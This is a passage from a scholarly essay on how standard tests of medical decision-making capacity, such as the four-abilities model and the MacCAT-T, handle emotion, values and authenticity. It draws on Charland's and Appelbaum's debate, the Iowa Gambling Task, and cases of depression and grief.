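# Emotion, Values and Authenticity in Tests of Decision-Making Capacity

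## What the standard tests of decision-making capacity measure

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself well enough that others must honour it. The term is used mainly in medicine, where people need capacity to accept or refuse a treatment or to join a research trial. Many authors call it "competence". Doctors and judges in many Western jurisdictions must presume that an adult has capacity, and they assess it only when they have reason to doubt it.

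Decision-making capacity became a separate question with informed consent, the doctrine that doctors and researchers need a person's informed and voluntary agreement before they act. The doctrine arose in the second half of the twentieth century, in response to physicians who routinely decided for their patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, people did not see the need for a fair way to tell who could decide until patients had begun to decide for themselves. The test is for people who have some of the mental abilities of an ordinary adult but lack others, and is not needed for infants or patients in a coma.

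If a patient has capacity, others must accept the patient's choice, even a refusal that will end the patient's life. Otherwise someone else decides, usually a relative, who may approve the treatment the patient is refusing. Abilities come in degrees, but a patient either has authority over a decision or doesn't, so the assessor has to say yes or no. The answer applies only to one decision at one time. Formally, only a court can declare a person incompetent, but in practice a clinician's assessment usually stands unless someone challenges it. A finding of incapacity doesn't settle what should happen next, because the patient's wishes still count, and forced treatment may fail or may damage the patient's trust in doctors they will need again.

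Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso (1996) point out in *Constructing Competence* that wrongly finding a person incapable takes away their right of self-determination, while wrongly finding a person capable does harm only if their decision puts their well-being at risk. A confused patient who happens to agree to the right treatment, for example, is not harmed by being found capable.

### Four abilities taken from court cases

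Most American assessors use the four-abilities model developed by the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. They set out the abilities in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), building on work by Loren Roth and colleagues in the 1970s. They drew the abilities from what American judges and legislators already required, without relying on a philosophical theory of autonomy. Berg and colleagues later reviewed the cases and statutes for each ability.

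Expressing a choice is the least demanding of the four abilities. A comatose patient cannot do it, and neither can someone who changes their mind too often for anyone to carry out the decision. Understanding means grasping the concepts in what the doctor discloses, such as the nature of the illness and the risks of the treatment. Every American jurisdiction appears to require at least these two abilities.

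Appreciation means accepting that the medical facts apply to oneself. In *Lane v. Candura* (1978), a Massachusetts appeals court upheld a woman's refusal to have a gangrenous leg amputated. She correctly believed that she had gangrene and would probably die without surgery. In *In re Roe* (1992), the state's highest court found a man with schizophrenia incompetent to decide about antipsychotic medication, because he denied that he was ill and so could not see any risk in going without it. Both patients refused what their doctors advised, but the judges looked at what each believed about the illness. A patient can show appreciation despite having a delusion. In an Ohio case, *In re Milton* (1987), a woman with cancer of the uterus preferred faith healing to treatment and wrongly believed that a well-known faith healer was her husband. The court let her refusal stand because she accepted that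 she was ill and would probably die untreated, and her belief in spiritual healing did not depend on the delusion.

Reasoning, the fourth ability, is the hardest to test and the one that legal standards include least often. It means processing the information logically, in line with one's own preferences. Berg and colleagues define it so that the premises a patient starts from do not matter. A patient who believes a drug will shrink him to microscopic size, and refuses it because he does not want that, reasons well. He fails on appreciation, because his belief about the drug is false. The model therefore tests a patient's factual beliefs but not what he wants or cares about.

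Patients who do badly on one ability often do well on another. *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995) tested 75 people in hospital with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with angina, and 249 volunteers from the same communities. On any single ability, about a quarter of the schizophrenia group scored in the range the researchers called impaired, but these were not always the same patients. The share who performed adequately on every ability tested was 48 percent for schizophrenia, 76 percent for depression, 88 percent for angina and 96 percent for the volunteers, who were not tested on appreciation because they had no illness to acknowledge. The cutoff for impairment was statistical, set so that fewer than 5 percent of the volunteers fell below it, and Grisso and Appelbaum warn against reading a score below it as a finding of incompetence.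 They also think their figures understate how common impairment is, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study.

### How an interviewer scores the answers

The instruments in that study were too long for everyday use. Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi therefore introduced a shorter interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, in *The MacCAT-T* (1997). They tested it on 40 patients recently admitted with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 40 matched people from the community. The patients did worse on average in understanding and reasoning, though many did as well as the comparison group. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, a 2025 review, found the tool in 22 articles, more than any other measure.

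The interview takes 15 to 20 minutes and concerns the patient's real decision. The interviewer explains the patient's disorder, the recommended treatment with its benefits and risks, and the alternatives. The interviewer then asks questions about each ability and scores each answer 2 if adequate, 1 if partial and 0 if inadequate.

| Ability | What the interviewer asks the patient to do | Range |
|---|---|---|
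| Understanding | Put into their own words the disorder, the treatment, and its benefits and risks | 0–6 |
| Appreciation | Say whether they think they have the disorder, and whether the treatment might help them | 0–4 |
| Reasoning | Name consequences of the options, compare the options, think of effects on daily life that the interviewer did not mention, and reach a choice that follows from the reasons given | 0–8 |
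| Expressing a choice | State clearly which option they want | 0–2 |

Some researchers add a separate score, from 0 to 8, for understanding the alternative treatments. The result is a profile of scores for different abilities. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, for example, 76 people with the disease averaged 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice but 0.7 out of 2 for understanding benefits and risks.

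*Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that the manual gives no pass mark or total score. Grisso and Appelbaum explained in 1995 that no single cutoff suits every case, because how much ability a person needs depends on the disorder, the treatment offered and the consequences of a bad decision. Researchers who need a cutoff set their own. *Treatment Decision Making Capacity in Forensic vs Non forensic Psychiatric Patients*, a study in five European countries, required three quarters of the maximum score on the first three abilities and the full score for choice. Only 34 percent of the forensic patients and 42 percent of the others met that standard, which does not show that the rest were unable to decide for themselves.

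Many of the other instruments cover less. *Assessing Decisional Capacity for Clinical Research or Treatment* (Dunn, Nowrangi and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 15 tools for treatment decisions. All tested understanding, but only nine seemed to test all four abilities. England and Wales have their own list, set by statute, in which "use or weigh" roughly corresponds to appreciation and reasoning in the American list.

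### A refusal that passes

*The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) describes a young, severely depressed person who has no hope for the future and refuses life-saving treatment for an acute illness. Suppose the illness is a blood infection, the treatment is two weeks of antibiotics in hospital, and a clinician assesses the patient using the MacCAT-T.

The patient explains that bacteria have got into the blood, that the drugs would very probably clear them, and that the drugs can upset the stomach and occasionally harm the kidneys. This earns six out of six. The patient also accepts having the infection and says the antibiotics would probably work, which earns four out of four. On reasoning, the patient says that death will come within days without the drugs, and that living on with them would mean more months of lying in bed and seeing nobody. The patient wants none of that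 and so refuses. This answer earns eight out of eight because it names consequences, compares the options, adds a detail of daily life that the doctor never raised, and ends in a choice that follows from the rest. The refusal earns two out of two because it is clear and does not waver.

A depressed patient can fail this interview. In the MacArthur study, depressed patients who saw no value in treatment most often said they were "too sick" for anything to help. Interviewers then asked them to imagine a medicine that had helped 90 percent of people as ill as they were, and withheld all credit for appreciation only from those who still saw no possible benefit. The patient with the infection does not believe they are too sick to be helped. Their hopelessness is about life after the cure, which no item in the interview covers.

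The interviewer also does not have to ask whether living or dying matters to the patient, or did a year ago, before the depression. No item covers whether the patient can imagine a day that feels different from today, how much the patient minds being harmed, or whether the refusal expresses a wish at all. In one version of the case that Harcarik and colleagues discuss, the patient does not care what the doctors do, and says no only because saying no requires nothing further. A good clinician may well ask about all this, and Berg and colleagues are explicit that the MacArthur instruments do not replace clinical judgement, but the answers would not change any of the four scores. Before the model was published, the psychiatrists Gutheil and Bursztajn (1986) warned, in *Clinicians' Guidelines for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence*, that incompetence in depression,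 mania or anorexia can be subtle enough to deceive both assessors and courts.

But a quite different patient could get the same scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has spent years on dialysis, cannot have a transplant, finds this life unbearable and accepts death as the way out. Many people who would want to stop the first patient would want to respect this one's decision.

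### Why the tests leave values alone

Defenders of the model have historical reasons for keeping it that way. Not so long ago, doctors often assumed that a patient who refused a beneficial treatment must be incapable, and they overrode the refusal. People with a mental illness or cognitive impairment fared worse, since doctors and courts tended to treat them as unable to decide anything, and many lost a great deal of freedom. This experience led to three constraints that nearly everyone who writes about capacity accepts.

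The first is value neutrality. An assessor may not find someone incapable merely because their values or choice are unusual or unwise. Some people refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds and die as a result, and doctors are supposed to respect the refusal. A Pennsylvania court held in *In re Yetter* (1973) that a refusal does not show incompetence just because it seems irrational or foolish. Most clinicians try to stay neutral by examining only how patients reach a decision: whether their beliefs and values are consistent with each other, whether they can rank what matters to them, and whether the chosen option serves what they rank highest. By this measure, a believer who refuses blood because of their faith is rational.

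Capacity is judged independently of diagnosis, so a diagnosis alone never shows incapacity. The MacArthur figures support this, since nearly half of the people hospitalized with schizophrenia performed adequately on every measure. Grisso and Appelbaum treat severe thought disturbance as a reason to assess capacity more closely, but it doesn't show incapacity by itself.

A test of capacity must be inclusive, meaning that most adults count as having capacity most of the time. A criterion that large numbers of ordinary people would fail is unacceptable for that reason alone. In 1989, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed that appreciation should include a sense of how it would feel to live with each outcome. Psychologists have since found repeatedly that people are very poor at predicting their own feelings, so a strict version of this requirement would disqualify almost everybody.

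Under these constraints, a doctor cannot judge a patient incapable just for being depressed or for choosing death. The doctor also cannot rely on the fact that a low mood is affecting the decision, because moods affect most people's decisions.

In 1995, Grisso and Appelbaum observed that clinicians still mostly questioned capacity when a patient refused treatment. About 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients refused, but between 23 and 52 percent of inpatients with schizophrenia, and between 5 and 24 percent of those with depression, might have had seriously impaired decision-making. Most of these impaired patients agreed to what the doctor proposed, and nobody checked their capacity.

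### Necessary but not always sufficient

The critics agree that a person needs each of the four abilities, at least to some degree, in order to decide, but they deny that the four are always enough. The four are enough for most patients, but in some cases, the critics say, a person has all four and still cannot make the decision because of their emotions or values, or because the choice is not authentic, meaning not truly the person's own. Researchers broadly agree that the MacCAT-T measures the four abilities well, and the critics are not disputing that.

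A single sound counterexample would prove the critics of the standard tests right, but the critics start from cases that they find obvious and a defender can dispute. A defender might say that the depressed patient's refusal is terribly sad but still the patient's to make. The argument then turns to the drawbacks of changing the tests. Berg and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who would depart from what courts and legislatures already require. Harcarik and colleagues report that Appelbaum wants to know whether a new criterion picks out people who really are impaired, whether it spares people who are not, and whether different assessors would reach the same verdict with it.

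Those demands are reasonable, but Berg and colleagues also gave the critics a precedent. They favoured adding appreciation to understanding partly because it identified impaired people whom a test of understanding alone would miss. In the schizophrenia group, understanding alone identified 28 percent as impaired, while the three main abilities together identified 52 percent. The same argument would support a further criterion if it identified people whom the existing four miss. Like appreciation, it would also put more people at risk of losing the right to make the decision.

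Much of the dispute is hard to follow because writers use the same words, especially "appreciation", for different things. Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, found that some authors use "appreciation" to mean a readiness to respond to evidence, others an emotional grasp of what the consequences would be like, and still others giving each consequence proper weight. Their review sorts the objections by two distinctions.

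People judge what is good or bad about a situation through emotions, which they feel, and values, which they endorse on reflection. Neither is the same as a factual belief. "I do not have gangrene" states a factual belief that may be false, and the test of appreciation assesses beliefs of this kind. Someone who says "I would rather die than lose my foot" is expressing an attitude to the facts, and may have those facts entirely right.

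The other distinction is between content-neutral and content-laden criteria, which Hermann and colleagues call procedural and substantive. An assessor using content-neutral criteria looks only at how a person decides, while one using content-laden criteria also judges what the person feels, values or chooses.

| | Emotion | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Content-neutral** | Too little feeling to show what matters; feeling so strong that thinking stops; a mood that produces choices out of character | No settled values, as in a young child or in advanced dementia; values that keep shifting; values that come from an illness and not from the person |
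| **Content-laden** | A mood that shuts out evidence about the future; a sense of worthlessness as the reason for refusing treatment | Giving a consideration far too much weight, as when a man refuses two weeks in hospital so as not to leave his house plants |

Writers have understandably said the most about emotion in content-neutral terms and the least about values in content-laden ones. To call the plant lover incapable, an assessor must decide that plants are not worth the risk to his health, and value neutrality rules that out. The content-neutral objections avoid this conflict but face other problems. A criterion that requires more feeling or steadier values than ordinary people have violates inclusivity. If the assessor discounts every value that an illness produces, the diagnosis alone may end up determining whether the person has capacity.

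The boundaries in the table are not firm. Hermann and colleagues discuss a patient who wants a treatment and knows it would help, but flees in panic at the sight of the needle. One could say that his fear overrides a desire he endorses, so the refusal is not really his; that panic stops him from thinking clearly; or that fear of a needle is too irrational to count as a reason for going without treatment. Hermann and colleagues find all three interpretations plausible and doubt that anyone can show which is right. The choice matters to a doctor who has to justify overriding the refusal, because only the third interpretation requires judging the fear itself.

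## Decisions made with too little emotion

Critics of the four-abilities model worry about patients who feel too little, as well as those who feel too much, such as a patient who flees from a needle. They think emotions carry information that people need to decide well.

Suppose a surgeon advises a keen hiker to have a foot amputated. The surgeon can give the odds of survival and describe how people walk with an artificial foot. But the patient learns how much it would matter never to climb a mountain again mostly by imagining that life and noticing how it feels. Hermann and colleagues found several versions of this idea in the literature. On these accounts, emotions show people what their situation means to them, help them form and keep track of goals, and move them to act. A patient who suppresses or lacks such feelings can still choose, but the choice may rest on the medical facts alone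 and reflect little of what matters to the patient.

A patient does not have to look upset to have capacity. One account that Hermann and colleagues quote requires people to notice their emotions, treat them as relevant, remember how they relate to past and preferred circumstances, and judge whether acting on them would do any good. Someone could do all of this calmly, and crying does not show that a person is doing any of it.

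Some patients with brain damage have anosodiaphoria: they acknowledge a disability but are strangely unconcerned about it. They would pass a test of appreciation, because their beliefs about the disability are correct, yet their indifference can seriously hold back their rehabilitation. A flat response can have a cognitive cause instead. Hermann and colleagues point out that people with certain memory impairments lack the cognitive ability to think about their own future.

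### Patients who could reason but chose badly

The critics' favourite evidence comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the frontal lobes. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) trace the modern descriptions to Blumer and Benson, who in the mid-1970s reported dramatic personality changes after damage to the lower prefrontal cortex. The patients became apathetic, irritable and disinhibited, and made decisions that often wrecked their careers and relationships. Standard tests showed little or no loss of intellect that could explain this.

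In 1985, Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient of this kind, whose case revived interest in the subject. Antoine Bechara, who worked with Damasio at the University of Iowa, calls this patient a modern counterpart to Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century railway foreman whose character changed after an iron bar passed through the front of his head. The Iowa group later studied many more such patients. Their intelligence had been normal before the injury and remained largely intact afterwards, but their ability to make personal and social decisions became severely impaired.

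Many of these patients excelled at a card-sorting test that requires the player to notice when the rule changes and adapt. At least one could still retrieve and use ordinary social knowledge. A patient like this might well do perfectly in a capacity interview.

Damasio explained the pattern with the somatic marker hypothesis. When people consider an option, they remember how similar choices turned out, and the memory brings back a trace of the feeling that went with it. This trace, the somatic marker, is a bodily state or the brain's representation of one. A bad marker discourages the person from choosing the option and a good one encourages it, sometimes without the person being aware of it. On this hypothesis, damage to the ventromedial region stops the markers from forming, so the patient can still list the consequences of an option but doesn't feel that any of them is a reason to stop.

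### The Iowa Gambling Task

The Iowa group designed a card game to reproduce the problem in the laboratory. The experimenter lends the player $2,000 in play money and sets out four decks of cards. Every card wins something, but some cards also carry a loss. The goal is to finish with as much money as possible, but the player does not know which decks are good or that the game ends after 100 cards. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the original payoffs card by card, and they add up as follows.

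| Deck | Win on each card | Total won in ten cards | Losses in ten cards | Total lost in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | $1,000 | Five, from $150 to $350 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | $1,000 | One, of $1,250 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | $500 | Five, of $50 each | $250 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | $500 | One, of $250 | $250 | +$250 |

The bad decks look better at first. Deck A gives two wins before its first loss, and deck B gives eight wins in a row. To do well, a player must therefore give up a deck that has been paying twice as much as the good decks.

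In an experiment published in 1997, the group had healthy people and patients with ventromedial damage play the game. They measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so gives a rough sign of emotional arousal, and paused the game at intervals to ask players what they thought was going on. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) summarizes the results. Healthy players typically had a hunch about the decks by around the fiftieth card and could explain which were good or bad by around the eightieth. But well before the hunch, their skin conductance had started to rise in the five seconds before a risky choice, and they had begun to favour the good decks.

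The patients' skin responded after a win or a loss, as everyone's did, but it did not respond before they chose, and they played badly. Several patients kept choosing from the bad decks after working out which ones they were, while some healthy players chose well without ever working it out. Bechara and colleagues concluded that knowing the situation is neither enough for a good decision nor always necessary for one.

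*Characterization of the decision-making deficit of patients with ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions* (Bechara, Tranel and Damasio, 2000), a later study by the group, found that these patients were insensitive to future consequences, whether good or bad. They chose according to immediate prospects even when the later punishments grew or the later rewards shrank. The researchers called this "myopia for the future".

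### What the card game can and cannot explain

The best-known criticism is that the Iowa group may have underestimated what healthy players knew, because it asked them only broad questions such as what was going on in the game. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) tested this with 40 students. Half answered the original questions, and their results matched the original ones. The other half filled in a detailed questionnaire in which they rated each deck, estimated what it won and lost, and chose which deck they would keep if they could keep only one. From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most of these students knew that one of the better decks was best. They knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. If healthy players know that much that early, an unconscious signal isn't needed to explain their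 choices.

Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal, conscious or unconscious, is present. They also asked why the patients who knew which decks were bad did not produce skin responses, if those responses merely reflect what a player knows. Maia and McClelland could not answer this directly from their own data, because they had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance.

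Later experiments with healthy people have cast doubt on the skin-conductance evidence. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded skin responses and asked players what they knew after every ten cards. The players did well, but their skin responses before a choice did not distinguish good decks from bad at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a task whose odds changed over time, and the hypothesis also failed several tests there. The question remains open, and a 2025 review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, still presents both the emotional and the cognitive explanations.

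The patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway matter much more to the debate about capacity than the question of whether healthy people sense the bad decks before they can describe them. It is hard to say what was wrong with these patients. Maia and McClelland suggested that the bad decks had rewarded them early on and that they could not reverse the habit of choosing them. Bechara and colleagues answered that a person needs a stop signal to reverse a habit, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. This answer protects the hypothesis, but almost any failure to stop would then count as a missing emotion. Their better point is that the patients did leave a bad deck after a loss, just as healthy players did. The patients came back to it sooner and more often, as if only the latest result counted.

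Poor performance on the task isn't specific to this kind of injury either. People with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and to the side, also do badly. Bechara and colleagues "entirely agree" that they do, and attribute it to poor working memory and other cognitive problems. So a clinician could not conclude from a low score that a patient lacks emotion.

The card game differs greatly from informed consent. A player learns the odds by losing money over 100 turns, whereas a patient usually hears the risks from a doctor and makes one choice, often with days to think about it. Bechara and colleagues say that choices with known odds and those with unknown odds may be different kinds of decision, and leave open whether the same brain systems handle both. They also report that on certain tasks, people with ventromedial damage decide better than healthy people, because emotion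 can mislead.

Maia and McClelland's students had no brain damage and still played worse than they knew how to. Some may have been exploring the decks or enjoying the risk. Failing to act on what one knows is common, and a capacity test that disqualified people for it would violate inclusivity.

The patients therefore show that a person can know the relevant facts, explain them correctly and still repeatedly choose badly, so a good interview does not guarantee a good decision. This is a real gap in the four-abilities model, though the finding is narrower than the critics sometimes claim. It is much less certain that missing emotion causes the bad choices. A record of disastrous choices also would not show that someone with such an injury cannot decide about a particular treatment, because capacity applies to one decision at a time.

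### Charland's argument that competence requires emotion

The philosopher Louis Charland gave the critics a more ambitious argument in two papers published in 1998. Most writers on competence had mentioned emotion only as something that interferes with it. Charland agreed that emotion can interfere, but argued that nobody could be competent without it.

One of the papers uses the MacArthur study as its example and focuses on appreciation. Charland argued that appreciation already has an emotional component and that the model's defenders had not sufficiently recognized this. As Hermann and colleagues describe the position, patients need both an intellectual grasp of being ill and the feel for possible outcomes that Buchanan and Brock had asked for. A man who agrees without visible emotion that his cancer will kill him holds the right belief and scores well on appreciation, but on this view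 he may not appreciate his situation at all.

The other paper is more general and begins with what emotions are. According to modern theories, emotions represent the world. Someone who fears an operation sees it as dangerous, and someone who is grieving sees something as lost. Emotions are therefore cognitive in an important sense, and they can bear on a decision much as beliefs do. On the older view, which Charland considered out of date, an emotion is only a sensation, like a stomach ache, so it can disturb a person's thinking but not contribute to it.

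Charland then borrowed an idea from the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman, who held that a competent person decides for "recognizable reasons", meaning reasons that other people can recognize as reasons. Charland argued that emotions are a class of recognizable reasons in their own right. Fear of a procedure, for instance, is an intelligible reason to refuse it. In the 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision-making capacity, Charland gave as examples hope or despair about getting well, and anger, fear or joy at the prospect of a procedure.

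The last step relies on the difference between theoretical reasoning, which is about what is true, and practical reasoning, which is about what to do. Consent requires practical reasoning, since the patient has to decide what will happen as well as work out what the scan shows. Charland held that emotions are active during practical reasoning and that the person usually feels them in the body. Someone who is competent to consent must therefore be able to have emotions and use them.

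The argument is convincing until this last step. Emotions can be reasons, but it doesn't follow that every competent decision includes an emotion. A man may take his blood-pressure tablets because he promised his wife he would, and feel nothing about it. Charland could answer that the man cares about his wife, and that caring is an emotional state even when it produces no feelings at the time. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this point most persuasively, arguing that a creature with no emotion of any sort would presumably care about nothing and so would have no basis for choosing.

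A person with no emotion probably could not make decisions, but hardly anybody has none. Damasio's patients reacted to winning and losing money, and anosodiaphoric patients are usually unconcerned about one thing rather than everything. Even if some emotion is necessary, an assessor still needs to know how much a patient must have, and about what.

Another difficulty with Freedman's idea is that an assessor must judge whether a reason is recognizable. Once emotions count as reasons, the assessor must judge them too, for instance by deciding whether this much fear of an anaesthetic is a recognizable reason for refusing a hernia repair. For this reason, Hermann and colleagues class the approach as content-laden. Charland wanted to give patients' feelings more respect, but an assessor could use the same theory to dismiss feelings that seem out of proportion.

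### Appelbaum's reply

Appelbaum (1998) replied in *Ought we to require emotional capacity as part of decisional competence?*, published in the same journal issue as the paper on appreciation. He called Charland's argument one of the most elaborate so far, but found in it the same "pernicious cognitive bias" that Charland had objected to in others.

Charland makes room for emotions by showing that they are cognitive, since they represent things and serve as reasons. Someone who truly rejected the bias toward cognition would say that feelings matter to a decision whether or not they resemble beliefs.

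This is a fair criticism of Charland's consistency, but it does not undermine the conclusion. If emotions do supply information about what matters to a person, then a patient who lacks them lacks that information, whatever philosophers call it. The criticism does more damage to the case for a separate emotional criterion. If emotions count because they inform the patient, such a criterion may be unnecessary, and assessors could simply look harder at whether the patient has taken in what the decision would mean. Charland's own paper on appreciation points in that direction.

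Appelbaum also had a political reason for caution. Liberal societies let people do things that harm them, such as smoking, partly because they assume people know best what is good for them. Appelbaum therefore held to a strict form of inclusivity, in which all but a tiny percentage of people stay in charge of their own decisions.

Even so, Appelbaum did not reject the idea outright. He thought there might be a stronger argument than Charland's, based on how emotions help people process information, which is essentially Damasio's line of thought. But he wrote that before anyone adds emotional capacity to the list, they must show that assessors can test for it and that doing so would be useful.

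Charland seems to have accepted part of this. Charland's later commentary, *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence*, described the objection about emotion as "entirely theoretical in nature". Charland was less patient with Appelbaum's broader point about the law. In the 2008 encyclopedia entry, Charland complained that the law's cognitive bias had become "a legal noose around the theoretical neck of capacity", and that medicine was treating patients only as thinkers, although they also feel.

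Appelbaum has the stronger argument on the practical question. Charland made a good case that a decision can go wrong because a person feels too little, and Appelbaum never showed otherwise. But Charland did not describe a patient whom a doctor could identify only by this criterion, and anyone proposing a new ground for taking away people's decisions should provide such an example.

### A study of emotion and consent

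Supady, Voelkel and colleagues (2011) sought evidence in an exploratory experiment, reported in *How is informed consent related to emotions and empathy?*. The 98 participants were healthy men and patients from a general psychiatric hospital and a forensic one. Each participant decided whether to join a later brain-imaging study. The researchers assessed their capacity to make this decision with the research version of the MacArthur interview, and separately tested their empathy and their ability to recognize emotions.

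People who did better on tests of emotion recognition and cognitive empathy (working out what another person is feeling) also scored higher for capacity. They were more likely to refuse to take part in the imaging study, too. This matters because doctors mostly question a patient's capacity when the patient refuses.

The study gives Charland less support than it may seem to. Participants had to read other people's emotions, whereas Charland's claim is about having emotions and using them in one's own decisions. Both sets of scores might also be explained by general mental ability, or by the mix of psychiatric patients and healthy men in the group, if the patients tended to do worse on everything.

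Another problem is that Supady and colleagues measured capacity with an interview built on the four abilities, so their results cannot identify the patients the critics need to find, those who have the abilities and still cannot decide. A defender of the model could even welcome the correlation, because it suggests that the existing interview already picks up some emotional difficulties. To meet Appelbaum's demand, a researcher would have to start with people who score well in the interview, measure their emotional responses to the decision, and then find out whether those with little response made choices that they themselves later regarded as mistakes.

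### People who usually decide without much feeling

In 2011, Mackenzie and Watts warned that an emotional criterion might also lead assessors to find autistic people incompetent merely because their emotional responses differ from the norm. Hermann and colleagues and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both treat the warning as serious. Many autistic and otherwise neurodivergent people can decide for themselves, and may do so by listing and comparing considerations with little visible emotion. An assessor who expects tears or dread at bad news could easily mistake their lack of visible emotion for a failure to understand the situation.

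Supady and colleagues' findings show how the mistake might happen. Difficulty in reading other people's emotions is common in autism. If assessors treated scores on an emotion recognition test as a sign of capacity, many autistic adults would be at a disadvantage unrelated to the treatment in question.

The usual answer is to compare how a patient makes a decision with how that patient normally decides. Hermann and colleagues describe a woman whose doctor has known her for years as someone who decides by intuition and feeling. One day she makes a decision in a cold and calculating way, and the doctor has reason to wonder whether something is wrong. The same applies to a coolly rational patient who suddenly relies on gut feeling alone. But if a patient has always decided without much emotion, the lack of it is not evidence of incapacity, and overruling the patient for that reason would fail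 to respect their individuality.

This is a sensible baseline. It protects autistic people from a standard made for others, and it still gives a doctor reason to look more closely at a patient who has changed. The change should do no more than that, because a frightening diagnosis may lead an impulsive person to think carefully, and it would be wrong to hold that against them. The doctor also needs to know how the patient used to decide, but in a hospital emergency they have often never met. A relative may be able to help, though one who disagrees with the patient's choice may be more likely to call it out of character.

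Comparing patients with their own baseline works less well for those whose cases started the debate. Twenty years after a frontal injury, the patient's usual style is the impaired one, so a doctor who compares this week's decision with last year's will find nothing wrong. The doctor could instead compare the patient with the person they were before the injury, but would then have to explain why the older style should still be the standard after two decades. In a slowly developing disease, such as frontotemporal dementia, there may be no clear "before". Hermann and colleagues acknowledge that using a personal baseline also conflicts with requiring a minimum of emotional involvement from everyone, since a person whose usual style falls below that minimum cannot be competent, however consistent they are.

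Hermann and colleagues suggest that an assessor might view the same lack of feeling differently depending on whether it comes from an identifiable brain injury or from autism. Most people would probably share that reaction, but it makes the person's capacity depend on the cause of the missing emotion. Two people could give the same answers with the same absence of feeling, and one would lose the right to decide because of their diagnosis. This comes close to breaking the rule that a diagnosis alone never shows incapacity. To avoid that, an assessor would need to show how the missing emotion had impaired this particular decision. For example, the patient might want to go on living, know that the treatment is the only way to do so, and still feel no motivation to accept it.

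## Decisions made in depression, grief or fear

A patient who wants to live and knows what would save them, but feels no motivation to accept it, may be depressed rather than brain-damaged. Depression, grief and fear are common in hospitals and often temporary. They can impair a decision in four ways. Strong emotion can disrupt attention and memory, or leave a person unable to give up a false belief about the future. A low mood can remove people's concern for their own welfare, or their belief that anything could change.

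Psychiatrists have mostly not seen depression as a threat to capacity. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* traces this attitude to a tradition, starting with Jean-Étienne Esquirol in the early nineteenth century, that treats depression as a disorder of the mood and not of the mind. On this view, depressed patients usually lack capacity only if they are also psychotic.

### When the patient cannot take the facts in

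Hermann and colleagues describe a patient who has just received a serious diagnosis and cannot stop crying. She cannot concentrate on what the doctor tells her or remember it long enough to think about it. The four-abilities model already covers her case, because she would fail the test of understanding. A doctor can often solve this problem by waiting a day, repeating the explanation or writing it down.

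*Beyond Cognition* (Bursztajn, Harding and colleagues, 1991) describes a retired professor of 72 who had severe heart failure and an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. He refused surgery to repair the aneurysm. His short-term memory was poor, so he took notes when his doctor spoke and recited the risks and benefits from them. He could even reproduce the surgeon's drawing of the operation. But he insisted that surgery would be a death sentence for him. He also said that he took no pleasure in living, and doubted that he ever would again, even with a healthier heart.

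The professor denied being depressed, though for three weeks he had been losing weight, waking early and enjoying nothing. A psychiatrist learned that the professor's wife had died 15 years before, after a minor operation that had seemed almost free of risk. She had a quick, deadpan wit, and the psychiatrist told the professor that he had sounded like her when he talked about his own proposed operation. The professor burst into tears. By the next visit he had slept through the night. He was angry about his illness, afraid of surgery and able to joke about his situation, and he decided to have the operation.

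### Beliefs that evidence does not change

Bursztajn and colleagues concluded that the notes had made up for the professor's poor memory but not for his grief. They argued that depressed people often reason from a false premise of "fixity", the belief that their mood will never change. They had commonly seen manic patients make a different error, which was to fixate on the risks of treatment and deny its benefits. They suspected that people with any mood disorder, or with unresolved grief, worry more than others about side effects and give less credit to benefits, but they had not tested this. They also noted that ordinary people want fuller warnings about side effects than doctors do, so a patient who dwells on the risks may be typical.

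The professor's case is weak evidence that he had been unable to decide, because people with full capacity also change their minds after a sympathetic conversation. If he had wept, slept well and still refused, his doctors would have found it much harder to say that grief had distorted his first answer. A standard interview might also have caught part of the problem. As part of appreciation, an assessor can examine a patient's beliefs about his medical prospects, which would include the professor's belief that surgery would kill him but not his belief that he would never enjoy life again.

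In *When Concretized Emotion-Belief Complexes Derail Decision-Making Capacity*, Halpern (2012) offers a theory of how beliefs shaped by emotion interfere with a decision. After a terrible event, some people become certain about their future because of how they feel now. They cannot feel differently or imagine feeling differently later, and they do not realize that the emotion is shaping what they believe. Halpern calls this state a concretized emotion-belief complex. Its defining feature is that the belief does not respond to evidence.

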